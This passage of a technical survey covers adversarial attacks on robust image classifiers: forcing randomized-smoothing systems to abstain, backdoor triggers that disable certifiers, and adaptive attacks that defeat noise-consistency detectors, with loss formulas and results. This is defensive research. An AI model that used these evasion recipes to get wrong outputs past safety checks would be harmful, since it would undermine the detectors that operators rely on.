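| 0.50 | 0.61 | 87% |
| 0.60 | 0.53 | 99.6% |

At a distance of 0.42, the expected count falls to the required 67, and beyond about that distance PREDICT is more likely to abstain than to answer. A change of this length, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, alters each one by about two colour levels. The certificate still holds at every distance in the table, since $g$ would return $A$ at each.

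If $q$ is the share of votes that the test requires, abstention becomes likely at a distance of about

$$\sigma\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big].$$

The unprotected strip at the edge of the certified region is therefore $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ wide, or 0.22 here, regardless of $p_A$. If an image's certified radius is smaller than that, the classifier will probably abstain even when the image is unaltered.

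Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force frequent abstentions just inside $R$. They suggest a version of the theorem that would certify both the winning class and a margin between the two classes. The formula above gives such a margin if $q$ is set high enough. To make PREDICT answer at least 99% of the time with 100 draws, $q$ must be about 0.77, which shrinks the guaranteed distance from 0.64 to about 0.27.

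*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) derives a radius of the same form for a controller that acts over many steps:

$$B_{\text{cert}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\kappa}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_L)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big]_+.$$

Here $p_L$ is a lower confidence bound on the probability of a desired event, $q$ is the probability the event must still have under attack, and $\kappa$ is a constant of the system. The event can include the requirement that the controller never abstains, so a designer can certify both that the system stays safe and that it keeps working.

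### What more draws cost

With more draws, PREDICT can decide closer votes. The table shows how this narrows the strip for the example image. Its last column gives the share of ImageNet photographs on which Cohen and colleagues' system abstained, with $\sigma=0.25$ and no attacker.

| Draws | Share of votes needed | Distance at which abstention becomes likely | Abstentions on clean ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
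| 100 | 67% | 0.42 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | 0.57 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 0.62 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 50.5% | 0.63 | Not reported |

As with the random fluctuation in FLSS's votes, making the strip ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many draws. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to make one prediction with 100 draws and 110 seconds to certify one image with 100,000.

Certification still takes too much computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that tight certificates usually require 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use 2,000 runs as their baseline and replace most of them with a test that needs a single run once the system has chosen a class. The test's guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average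 over future inputs, not for any particular input. The rate at which it approves predictions that an attacker has changed is at most 5% on average. It also certified 56% of ImageNet images, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

To recover the lost certificates, Zargarbashi and colleagues can run the full procedure whenever the quick test fails to certify an image. The combination averages 829 runs per image. An attacker who made the quick test fail on every image would raise that to about 2,000 and eliminate the saving, even if the full procedure then certified them all. Methods that adapt the number of samples to the input have a similar weakness. *RRISE* (2026) describes some that use few samples on easy inputs and more on ambiguous ones, so an attacker who makes images ambiguous also increases the number of samples they require.

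### Certifying every image before answering

PREDICT only tests which class is ahead. Some systems instead certify each image as it arrives and abstain if its certified radius is below a required value $r$. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use of a certificate. The image may already have been altered, but it must have the same class as the original if the original lies within its certified region.

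This rule makes it easier to force an abstention. By the bound above, moving an image a distance $d$ can reduce its certified radius by up to $d$. If a system requires a radius of 0.32, a change of length 0.32 may be enough to make it abstain on the example image, whose radius is 0.64. So to guarantee an answer against an attacker limited to changes of length $r$, the clean image needs a radius of at least $2r$, even if the system computes every probability exactly.

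Certification also needs a clearer vote than prediction. Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure abstains unless it can show that the leading class has more than half of all votes, while PREDICT needs only a clear lead over the runner-up. If "dog" has 40 votes, "cat" has 10 and the rest are scattered, PREDICT answers "dog" but the certification procedure abstains. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that abstention rates tend to be higher for certification than for prediction. Its networks, trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier, abstained substantially less often than Cohen and colleagues' networks at every radius tested.

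Publishing certificates also helps the attacker. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that certificates show where adversarial examples can and cannot exist, and recommend giving them only to trusted users. For an attacker who wants abstentions, the published radius shows which images the classifier is closest to refusing.

### Attacks on smoothing as deployed

The worst case in these calculations is a classifier with a flat boundary. Real networks have curved boundaries, so an attacker may have to move an input much further. *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs with three attacks that use only the returned class, each limited to 2,000 queries.

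They first had to redefine success, because a sampled classifier can give one image different labels on different tries. For a chosen level $P_a$, an altered image $x_a$ counts as adversarial if

$$P\big[g_{\sigma,n}(x_a)\neq g_\sigma(x_o)\big]\ge P_a,$$

where $x_o$ is the original, $g_\sigma$ the ideal smoothed classifier and $g_{\sigma,n}$ the version that samples $n$ copies. Raising the level to 80% forced the attacks to move only slightly further.

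The successful changes were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii, but the attackers could not use gradients. A white-box attacker would probably find shorter changes, so smoothing may be less than 30 times safer than its certificate. Maho and colleagues also used a plain majority vote that never abstained, so the attacks had to cross the decision boundary. Against PREDICT, an attacker who wanted a refusal could stop before reaching that boundary.

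Smoothing resisted the attacks better with fewer samples. All three attacks use a binary search to locate the boundary between two classes, and random answers near the boundary disrupt the search. Maho and colleagues therefore recommend few samples and little noise for a practical defence. If the system can abstain, using fewer samples has the drawback of widening the strip around the boundary where it refuses to answer, because PREDICT then needs a more lopsided vote. This strip is also where random answers disrupt the attacks. Reducing the noise narrows the strip, since its width is proportional to $\sigma$.

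### High abstention rates without an attacker

Smoothed classifiers may already abstain often when nobody is attacking them. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, used two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to classify records of network traffic as normal or as types of attack. Ordinary smoothing adds isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every feature. Li instead added noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. With 200 draws and $\alpha=0.001$, the leading class needed about 123 votes. The models abstained at these rates on unaltered records:

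| Dataset and model | Isotropic noise, % | Tailored noise, % |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 68 | 8 |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 44 | 14 |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 15 | 3 |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0 |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B | 76 | 78 |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | 27 | 60 |

Much of the improvement on CIC-IDS-2018 comes from how the models were trained. Both columns use models trained on tailored noise, so isotropic noise disturbed features that were steady during training. When Li trained separate models on isotropic noise, the advantage of tailored noise in certified accuracy on this dataset fell from as much as 72 percentage points to between 4 and 19. On RT-IoT2022, the models' predictions were unstable even under the noise they had trained on, and tailoring the noise did not reduce abstentions.

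Li did not try to force abstentions, but the certified radii indicate how difficult it would be. For LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, the median radius among answered records was 0.456. That is the largest radius that 200 draws can certify at this noise level, so all 200 votes must have agreed for at least half of these records. The smallest attack budget in the study allows a change of 0.05 in each of 14 features, or a Euclidean length of at most 0.19. The certification bound implies that a record at the median would still get at least 86% of its votes for the same class after such a change, and the system would almost certainly answer. An attacker with this budget could force abstentions only on the less stable records.

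### Backdoors that disable the certifier

The attacks described so far alter an image after training. An attacker who can interfere with training may need only a small mark on the image. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a chosen mark, or trigger, switches on. Their trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of the image.

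They attacked bound-based certifiers, which do not sample. Such a certifier calculates a lower bound $\underline{o}_k$ and an upper bound $\overline{o}_k$ on each class's score over all permitted changes to the image. It certifies the prediction if the winner's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, and the system abstains otherwise. In the direct attack, the attacker controls training and adds this loss on images with the trigger:

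$$L_{\text{bckd}}=\max\Big(0,\;\min_{i\ne y}\big(\underline{o}_y-\overline{o}_i\big)\Big).$$

The loss is positive while the true class $y$ can be certified and falls to zero when another class's upper bound reaches the lower bound for $y$. Other loss terms keep the network accurate and certifiable on images without the trigger, so ordinary testing reveals nothing wrong.

In one version of the attack, on handwritten digits, the network could certify none of the images with the trigger, a drop of 95 percentage points. It could still certify 94.1% of images without the trigger. The network classified 98.6% of the triggered images correctly, so by abstaining on them the system would have withheld answers that were nearly all correct.

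In the indirect attack, the attacker only adds images to the training data, each with the trigger and a random label, so the network cannot learn a stable prediction for triggered images. The paper's abstract attributes a 95-point drop to poisoning 1% of the data, but the detailed results show a drop that large only for the direct attack. With 1% poisoning, the certified share of triggered digits fell from 88.3% to 3.5% in one set of results and to 15.6% in another for what appears to be the same setup. On traffic signs, with a network trained specifically to be certifiable, the share fell from 83.0% to 40.8%.

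When a network had been trained for certification, the indirect attack sometimes caused certified mistakes instead of abstentions. At the largest pixel change tested on digits, such a network still certified 93.6% of triggered images, but its accuracy on triggered images averaged 8.8% across the limits tested.

Existing backdoor defences did little against the attack. Two missed the backdoor because they check whether the trigger favours a particular class or activates a few outputs unusually strongly, and training on random labels causes neither. Removing the least active 75% of units in one layer raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean images. Lorenz and colleagues think similar backdoors would probably work against randomised smoothing, but did not test this. The idea is plausible because a network that learned random labels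 for triggered images might also give scattered votes under noise.

### The load on the fallback

A system that abstains needs a fallback, such as a simpler classifier or a human reviewer. Lorenz and colleagues describe its effect with two formulas, where $a$ is the share of inputs on which the system abstains:

$$u_{\text{total}}=(1-a)\,u_{\text{model}}+a\,u_{\text{fallback}},\qquad c_{\text{total}}=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

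The first gives the average quality of the answers, and the second gives the average time per input. The model runs on every input, so the fallback's time is added to the model's. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an image. At that ratio, the whole system takes on average 81 times as long as the model alone if it abstains on 8% of inputs, and 681 times as long if it abstains on 68%.

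Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. An attacker could hide the trigger in a software library that many apps use. The reviewers would then receive a flood of harmless apps, and new releases and security updates would wait behind them. A fallback sized for occasional hard cases would fail, so they advise building one that can handle the full load. They also call for worst-case limits on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. For randomised smoothing, the margin version of the certificate gives such a limit against altered images, but not against poisoned training data.

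### When the operator creates the uncertainty

An operator can use Rabanser's training attack, described earlier, to make its own system abstain on chosen inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that trains its model to be uncertain about a group of applicants, then sends them into a long review process instead of openly rejecting them.

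Their training method, Mirage, uses the ordinary loss for most people. For the targeted group, it pulls the model's probabilities towards

$$t_\varepsilon(\ell\mid x,y)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon+\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if }\ell=y,\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $y$ the correct one. With two classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the model learns to give the correct class a probability of 0.55. It still ranks the classes correctly, so an audit of accuracy finds no problem, but any threshold above 0.55 makes it abstain.

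Mirage targets systems that abstain when the largest class probability is low. It might fail against a vote over noisy draws, because if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 in every draw, that class still wins every vote. The operator would have to train the model to predict different classes on different draws.

The audit of stated confidence described earlier can expose the false uncertainty only if the auditor has reference cases from the targeted group, because the model's confidence is normal on other inputs.

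## Why agreement among samples does not show that an answer is right

An attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted must make the noisy predictions agree on it. Defences that reject on disagreement assume that this is hard to do. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Random noise rarely changes the prediction for a natural image.
2. Random noise often changes the prediction for an adversarial image.
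3. So if noise leaves a prediction unchanged, the image is probably natural and the answer is probably right.

The first premise is only partly true of FLSS, which rejects about a quarter of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The conclusion also depends on unaltered images being classified correctly, but FLSS misclassifies about one in ten of those it accepts. These faults reduce coverage and accuracy but leave the argument roughly intact. The second premise is much weaker, because it generalises from attacks that were not designed to make the wrong prediction stable.

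### Attacks that stop at the boundary

One of the early detectors based on this reasoning comes from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. It flags images whose predictions vary too much under dropout, which it measures over $T=50$ runs:

$$U(x)=\frac1T\sum_{s=1}^{T}\hat y_s^{\top}\hat y_s-\bar y^{\top}\bar y,\qquad \bar y=\frac1T\sum_{s=1}^{T}\hat y_s.$$

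Here $\hat y_s$ is the vector of class probabilities from run $s$. $U$ is zero if every run gives the same probabilities.

Feinman and colleagues tested several attacks, including two versions of the basic iterative method, which takes repeated small FGSM steps much as PGD does. One version stops at the first misclassification, while the other runs for a fixed number of steps and usually goes well past that point. The table shows how often the attacked image had a higher $U$ than the original.

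| Attack | MNIST, % | CIFAR-10, % |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5 | 92.9 |
| Basic iterative, stopping at the first misclassification | 99.2 | 83.4 |
| Basic iterative, continuing past it | 60.7 | 4.0 |

On CIFAR-10, running the attack for longer reversed the result. In 96% of cases, the prediction was at least as stable for the attacked image as for the original, even though the attack's objective had no term for uncertainty. The longer attack needed larger changes, with an average Euclidean length of 2.14, compared with 0.48 for the version that stopped early.

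The full detector still caught most of these images because it also estimates how densely the training data cover the region around an image's features. That density was lower for the attacked image than for the original in 98.8% of cases. Using both measures, the detector had an area under the curve (AUC) of 95.4% against the longer attack and 85.5% against all the attacks on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50%. Neither score measures how well the dropout variance alone detects the longer attack.

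### What agreement measures

Suppose a flat boundary separates "dog" from "cat". If an image is a distance $d$ from the boundary and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the share of noisy copies that stay on the image's own side is

$$q=\Phi(d/\sigma).$$

The formula does not depend on the true class. For example, if a photograph of a dog is 0.3 from the boundary and $\sigma=0.25$, about 88% of its noisy copies get the label "dog". An attacker who moves it 0.35 towards the boundary puts it just across, where only 58% of the copies get "cat", and a strict consistency check would reject it. If the attacker moves it 0.8 instead, 98% of the copies get "cat", so the altered photograph has more consistent predictions than the original.

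Requiring agreement therefore makes the attacker use a larger change, but it does not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when both inputs are equally far from the decision boundary. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that in logistic regression, a simple model, this distance determines both the model's confidence and how well its prediction withstands Gaussian noise.

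Deep networks have curved boundaries, so an input's distance from the boundary is only an approximate guide to how well its samples will agree. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) found that adversarial images were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than natural ones, at 0.37 on average compared with 0.27. Yet noise had a more distinctive effect on the adversarial images. The paper describes such an image as sitting in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class, so noise in most directions pushes it back towards that class. Agreement in a real network is therefore better understood as the share of the surrounding space that has the same prediction, and that share can also be large around a wrong prediction.

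Strong enough agreement can rule out an attack by certifying the submitted image, as in randomised smoothing, but this takes far more agreement than FLSS requires. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of 1.74. With pixel noise of $\sigma=0.5$, certifying against changes of that length requires a true vote share of about 99.97%. If the allowed error rate is 0.001, a hundred identical votes show only that the true share is at least about 93%, which rules out changes shorter than 0.75. Even a sufficient certificate would show only that the attacker had not changed the answer, and the answer for the original image could still be wrong.

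### Three detectors before and after stronger attacks

Researchers have broken three well-known detectors of this type by searching for wrong predictions that were as stable as predictions on natural inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defeated the dropout-variance test. Tramèr and colleagues defeated the test proposed in *The Odds are Odd* and the detector that *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) built from two opposing checks.

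The table gives the percentage of attacked images detected. The middle column gives the results of the first attempt to evade the detector. In the last two rows, the detector's own designers made that attempt.

| Detector | Attack that ignores the detector | First adaptive attack | Later adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance | 95 | 60 | 2 |
| *The Odds are Odd* | 99.1 | 71.4 | 0 |
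| Two opposing checks | 91.5 | 26.4 | 0 |

The first row starts from the CIFAR-10 result, the second is for CIFAR-10, and the third is for ImageNet. False alarm rates differ between the rows, so the table does not rank the detectors. In the last row, the first two figures are for PGD with a 10% false alarm rate.

### One change that works under every dropout pattern

Carlini and Wagner start from an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class $t$:

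$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(x').$$

The loss $\ell$ falls as the logit for $t$ rises above the others, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of this loss relative to the size of the change. The first attempt to evade the detector treated "adversarial" as an extra class whose score was highest whenever the dropout variance exceeded the threshold, so the attack also had to make $t$ score higher than this class. The detector still caught 60% of the images.

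They traced the failure to a difference in scale. The variance depends on class probabilities, which can range over several orders of magnitude, while logits usually vary by about one. No single value of $c$ worked well, so gradient descent rarely found an image that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

Their second attempt left the variance out of the objective. They fixed $K$ dropout patterns, which gave them $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, and looked for one change that made all of them predict $t$:

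$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_j(x')_i-Z_j(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how far $t$ should lead in each network. If $t$ scores highest under enough different patterns, it will probably score highest under new ones too, and the variance will be low even though the attack never calculates it. This version of the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The attack needed larger changes, as expected from the flat-boundary example. On MNIST the average length of the changes rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which Carlini and Wagner considered close to visible. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still could not see the difference. Of the ten detectors they tested, this was the only one they did not regard as completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for future work.

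Their attack could make the change as large as needed, so a defence with a fixed limit might block some of the images it found. A thorough test of the later dropout detector from Sheikholeslami and colleagues should include this loss, with dropout patterns drawn from that detector's own sampling probabilities.

### Matching natural images in both stability and confidence

The test that Roth and colleagues designed uses more information than a vote. They found that noise rarely makes the true class of an adversarial image the most likely one again, but it does tend to move the logits in that direction. If the network predicts class $y$ and $z_i$ is the logit for another class $i$, the test measures

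$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\mathbb E_\delta\Big[\big(z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big)-\big(z_i(x)-z_y(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is random noise. A positive value means that noise helps class $i$ catch up with the prediction. The detector standardises the values using natural images and flags the input if any class exceeds its threshold. The class that exceeds its threshold by the most then serves as a guess at the true one.

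On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the test flagged 99.1% of images attacked with PGD and 0.2% of clean ones. The designers also attacked the test by averaging the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies, so that the classifier would still predict the wrong class under noise. The test still flagged 71.4% of these attacked images and 4.5% of clean ones.

Tramèr and colleagues explained why averaging was not enough by splitting the statistic in two:

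$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}_{s_2}.$$

A high $s_1$ means that noise often changes the prediction, and a high $s_2$ means that the network is very confident without noise. The detector uses their sum, so a high value of either one can make an image fail. The example below uses invented numbers and a threshold of 2.

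| Image | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photograph | −7 | 8 | 1 | Passes |
| PGD | −25 | 40 | 15 | Flagged |
| Smallest change that causes an error | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Flagged |
| PGD averaged over noise | −34 | 40 | 6 | Flagged |
| Imitation of a natural photograph | −7 | 8 | 1 | Passes |

PGD keeps increasing the wrong class's lead, so adding noise can lower the classifier's confidence a lot. Averaging the attack over noise makes that lead hold up better, but it remains abnormally large. An attack that looks for the smallest change produces an image so close to the decision boundary that noise easily moves it back across. To avoid rejection, an adversarial image must be classified about as stably and confidently as a natural one.

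An attacker can get both properties by copying them. Tramèr and colleagues chose a natural image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This attack makes the network's logits for an altered photograph of a dog resemble its logits for a real photograph of a cat. The detector must accept most real photographs to be useful, so it should also accept a close enough imitation. The attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the altered images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten.

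Those remaining detections occurred because the attack matched only the logits without noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching objective over noise, detection fell to zero, below the false-alarm rate on natural images. Averaging over noise therefore helped once the attack had the right objective.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found nearly the same attack. They calculated the average logits of natural images in each class, with and without noise, and matched both averages instead of copying one photograph. On CIFAR-10, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected at most 2.2% of their images at any of four noise levels. It detected between 48.8% and 88.2% of images from an attack that only averaged a standard loss over noise.

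Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the detector. They trained a small neural network on the logits of imitation images, and it caught 62.7% of them, but an attack aimed at this new detector reduced the figure to 1.7%. Training the detector repeatedly against such attacks raised the final detection rate only to 2.9%. They concluded that no statistic of the logits can separate natural from adversarial images.

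That conclusion is too broad for experiments on one ordinary network and one dataset. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that matching another class's logits is hard when the network has been adversarially trained, and they leave open how well the test would work on such a network. FLSS uses adversarial training, so imitation might not work against FLSS even though it worked against these detectors.

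### Stable predictions near a boundary

Yu and colleagues accepted that a noise check alone "can be easily bypassed" and added a second check to catch images whose predictions were too hard to change. Their detector adds Gaussian noise to the image and measures the total change in the class probabilities. It also runs two gradient attacks on the image, one towards a chosen class and one towards any other class, and counts the steps each needs to change the prediction. The detector rejects the image if the noise changes the probabilities too much or a gradient attack takes too many steps.

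The design relies on an unusual combination of properties in natural images. Random noise seldom changes the classifier's prediction, but a gradient attack can change it in a few steps. If an attacker pushes an image deep into the wrong class so that noise doesn't change the prediction, the image should fail the second check, because a gradient attack would then need more steps to change it.

Yu and colleagues' own attack seemed to confirm this conflict. On ImageNet, it could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 colour levels, and the detector had a false-alarm rate of 20%. When PGD took small optimisation steps, 58.5% of the attacked images failed the noise check and 20.5% failed the chosen-class gradient check. With larger steps, 6.6% failed the noise check and 72.4% failed the gradient check. The combined detector caught at least 49% of the attacked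 images in every setting, and Yu and colleagues described the two criteria as mutually exclusive.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the objective was at fault. It combined four terms, one to change the class and three to pass the checks, and they doubted that gradient descent could satisfy all four. They first ran PGD for 100 steps to get a confident wrong prediction $x'$. Then they searched along the straight line between that image and the original:

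$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x.$$

If a point on the line passed the noise check but needed too many gradient steps to reach a boundary, the attack moved it back towards the original. If it failed the noise check but was close enough to a boundary, the attack moved it away from the original. If it failed both checks, the attack started again from a new $x'$.

Tramèr and colleagues often found a point that passed both checks. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either dataset. An image could therefore meet both criteria, even though the designers had not found one using their own objective. Tramèr and colleagues did not need to imitate a natural image, and left that approach as an exercise for readers.

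The detector may have been a weak implementation of its idea. Standard PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, but the detector's gradient check did not, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version would probably have worked better, but they did not test it. The check was also slow, taking about five seconds for a natural image.

### Attacks that try to make FLSS accept a wrong answer

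Addepalli and colleagues tried six attacks (A1 to A6) meant to make FLSS accept a wrong prediction rather than reject the input. Four imitate features or move away from them, one does this and also reduces the noise, and one targets the sampled predictions.

Features are a natural target because an image affects the vote only through the mean vector $\mu(x)$ and the spread vector $\sigma(x)$. If an altered photograph of a dog had the same mean and spread as a photograph of a cat, the classifier head would receive features from the same distribution for both, so the system would accept, reject and label them with the same probabilities.

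A1 tries to achieve this by minimising the KL divergence between the two feature distributions. With the altered image first and $x_t$ as the target image, the divergence is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{512}\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_j(x_t)}{\sigma_j(x')}+\frac{\sigma_j(x')^2+\big(\mu_j(x')-\mu_j(x_t)\big)^2}{2\,\sigma_j(x_t)^2}-\frac12\right].$$

A gap between the means increases the loss more on features where the target has little noise. A2 ignores the noise and minimises only the squared distance between the mean vectors. For both attacks, Addepalli and colleagues took one random target image from each of the ten classes and reported the worst result across all attempts. An attack that imitated one random target perfectly could still fail, because FLSS also rejects many unaltered images, but using several targets reduces this risk.

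A3 and A4 have no target and move the features as far as possible from those of the clean image, measured by KL divergence in A3 and squared distance in A4. A5 resembles A2 but also reduces the variance at the encoder's output, so that all the draws produce similar features.

A6 is the most direct attempt to make the samples agree. It draws 100 predictions and gives all of them the same randomly chosen target class $t$:

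$$L_{\text{A6}}=-\sum_{s=1}^{100}\ln C_t(x',\epsilon_s).$$

Minimising this loss should push every vote towards $t$. Because all the samples share one target, their gradients do not cancel, unlike in RA3.

The results are for the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as before, in percentages. "Vote correct" is the accuracy before FLSS rejects anything.

| Attack | What it optimises | Vote correct | FW | Accuracy on accepted inputs | MPR |
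|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Target's feature distribution | 58.5 | 20.5 | 69.71 | 41.9 |
| A2 | Target's mean features | 59.2 | 19.3 | 71.57 | 43.6 |
| A3 | Distance from the clean distribution | 62.7 | 17.2 | 74.61 | 39.9 |
| A4 | Distance from the clean mean | 62.9 | 16.6 | 74.88 | 41.0 |
| A5 | Target's mean features and low variance | 58.6 | 19.8 | 70.57 | 43.2 |
| A6 | One random class for all samples | 70.2 | 10.3 | 84.27 | 40.3 |

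A1 was the strongest of the six attacks. It had the same FW as ordinary PGD, though PGD left a lower accuracy on accepted inputs. A1 produced a wrong vote on 41.5% of the images and got a wrong answer accepted on 20.5%, so the threshold blocked every wrong vote on about half of the images where the attack produced one. In FLSS, disagreement is useful evidence of an error, but accuracy on accepted inputs was still only about 70%.

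Having a target helped both A1 and A2 cause more wrong acceptances than A3 and A4, which only had to move away from the original. An image can leave the region where "dog" wins without reaching one where another class gets 33 votes. A3 also maximises nearly the same divergence that the $KL_2$ term keeps small during training, so FLSS has been trained directly against the kind of movement that A3 searches for.

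Optimizing for low variance made almost no difference. A5 got a wrong answer accepted on 19.8% of images, compared with 19.3% for A2, a difference of five images in 1,000. The vote formula probably explains why. With two classes, reducing the noise $s$ raises the vote share of whichever class has the higher mean score. Less noise therefore helps the attacker only if the attack has already put the wrong answer, "cat", ahead. If "dog" is still ahead, less noise makes the right answer more secure, and the attacker has wasted part of the change to the image.

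A6 did worst, even though its objective is the closest to the attacker's goal. FLSS wrongly accepts an estimated 7.8% of clean images, and A6 raised that rate by only about 2.5 points. The loss that defeated the dropout detector also pushed many random networks toward the same wrong class, but it was used with changes of any size against a network without adversarial training. A6's changes were limited to 8/255, and it targeted one random class per image. Comparing A6 with PGD is further complicated by other differences.

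The six general attacks from the main evaluation, taken together, got FLSS to accept a wrong answer on 33.1% of these 1,000 images, so the poor results for A6 do not show that wrong predictions rarely agree enough to be accepted. Accuracy on accepted inputs fell to 55.39%, well below the accuracy under any attack designed around the features or the vote.

### Agreement between different models

Consistency checks did better in a multi-task detector from 2026, which still had an AUC of 0.95 against an attack that put a heavy weight on agreement. However, this detector compares different models, while FLSS compares random draws from one model.

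This difference may matter a great deal because the draws in FLSS share their mean features, so one change can shift all 100 predictions at once. Separate models have different weights, and a change that fools one may not fool another. Carlini and Wagner saw a milder form of this with dropout, where fooling many random versions of a network was about as hard as making an adversarial image that transferred to a separately trained network. The multi-task result therefore supports comparing models more than it supports comparing samples. Models can still share a mistake, so their agreement does not prove an answer right either.

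### Consistent mistakes in language models

In a 2026 pilot study with no attacker, a language model gave identical outputs in all ten draws for about 12% of hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Checking for agreement would not catch these errors, yet systems that sample several answers from a language model often rely on it, on the reasoning that a model that invented an answer should invent a different one next time.

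If the model gives a false answer with probability $q$ on each draw, ten draws in a row will all give that answer about 11% of the time when $q$ is 0.8 and 35% when $q$ is 0.9. If the model has learned the false answer so firmly that $q$ is close to one, the answer will almost always pass the agreement check.

More samples would expose some of the less stable mistakes. An answer with $q=0.9$ would appear in a hundred samples in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts. But a mistake that the model makes every time would pass with any number of samples, and only a check against something other than the model's own answers could find it.

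## Why some of these attacks were weaker than expected

Most attacks designed for FLSS did worse than general attacks. They should have done at least as well, because an attacker who knows how a defence works can always use a general attack instead. On the subset of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, six general attacks together cut accuracy on accepted inputs to 55.39% and got 49.5% of images rejected. The best attack designed to make FLSS accept wrong answers left accuracy at 69.71%. Only the entropy attack got more images rejected than the general attacks did, by 13 images.

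Part of the gap comes from the scoring. For the six general attacks, an image counts as a failure if any of them succeeds, whereas Addepalli and colleagues score each specialised attack alone. Ordinary PGD, which is also a single attack, left accuracy at 67.40%, only 2.3 points lower than the best specialised attack, A1. But A1 still did slightly worse than PGD, which ignores the voting rule, even though A1 had ten tries at each image, one for each target class.

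### Three reasons for a weak attack

The surrogate objective may not match the decision rule, so the attack reaches a high value of its objective and the system's decision stays the same. The search may be poor, so it misses images that would have worked. Or the classifier may be robust, with no such image within 8/255. All three produce the same accuracy figure, but other measurements can tell them apart:

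| Cause | Objective when the attack ends | What improves the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched objective | High and no longer rising | A different objective |
| Poor search | Still rising, or very different between starting points | More steps, more starting points or another step size |
| Real robustness | Either | Only a larger limit on the change |

Without a certificate, the only evidence that a defense is robust is that many good attacks have failed against it. FLSS has no certificate, and Addepalli and colleagues do not report the final values of their attack objectives. RA2's two terms conflict, which is enough to identify a mismatch. The cause of RA4's weakness is still unknown.

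More steps and random restarts barely strengthened ordinary PGD. Running it for 1,000 steps instead of 100 changed accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images from 67.89% to 67.88%, and ten random starting points lowered it only to 67.72%. On CIFAR-100, the three figures were 48.00%, 47.88% and 47.62%. PGD had apparently lowered accuracy nearly as far as it could with its loss, so a stronger attack would need a different one.

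### The six general attacks

The main FLSS evaluation combines six attacks of 100 steps each:

- PGD raises the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-CE uses the same loss but adjusts its step size during the attack.
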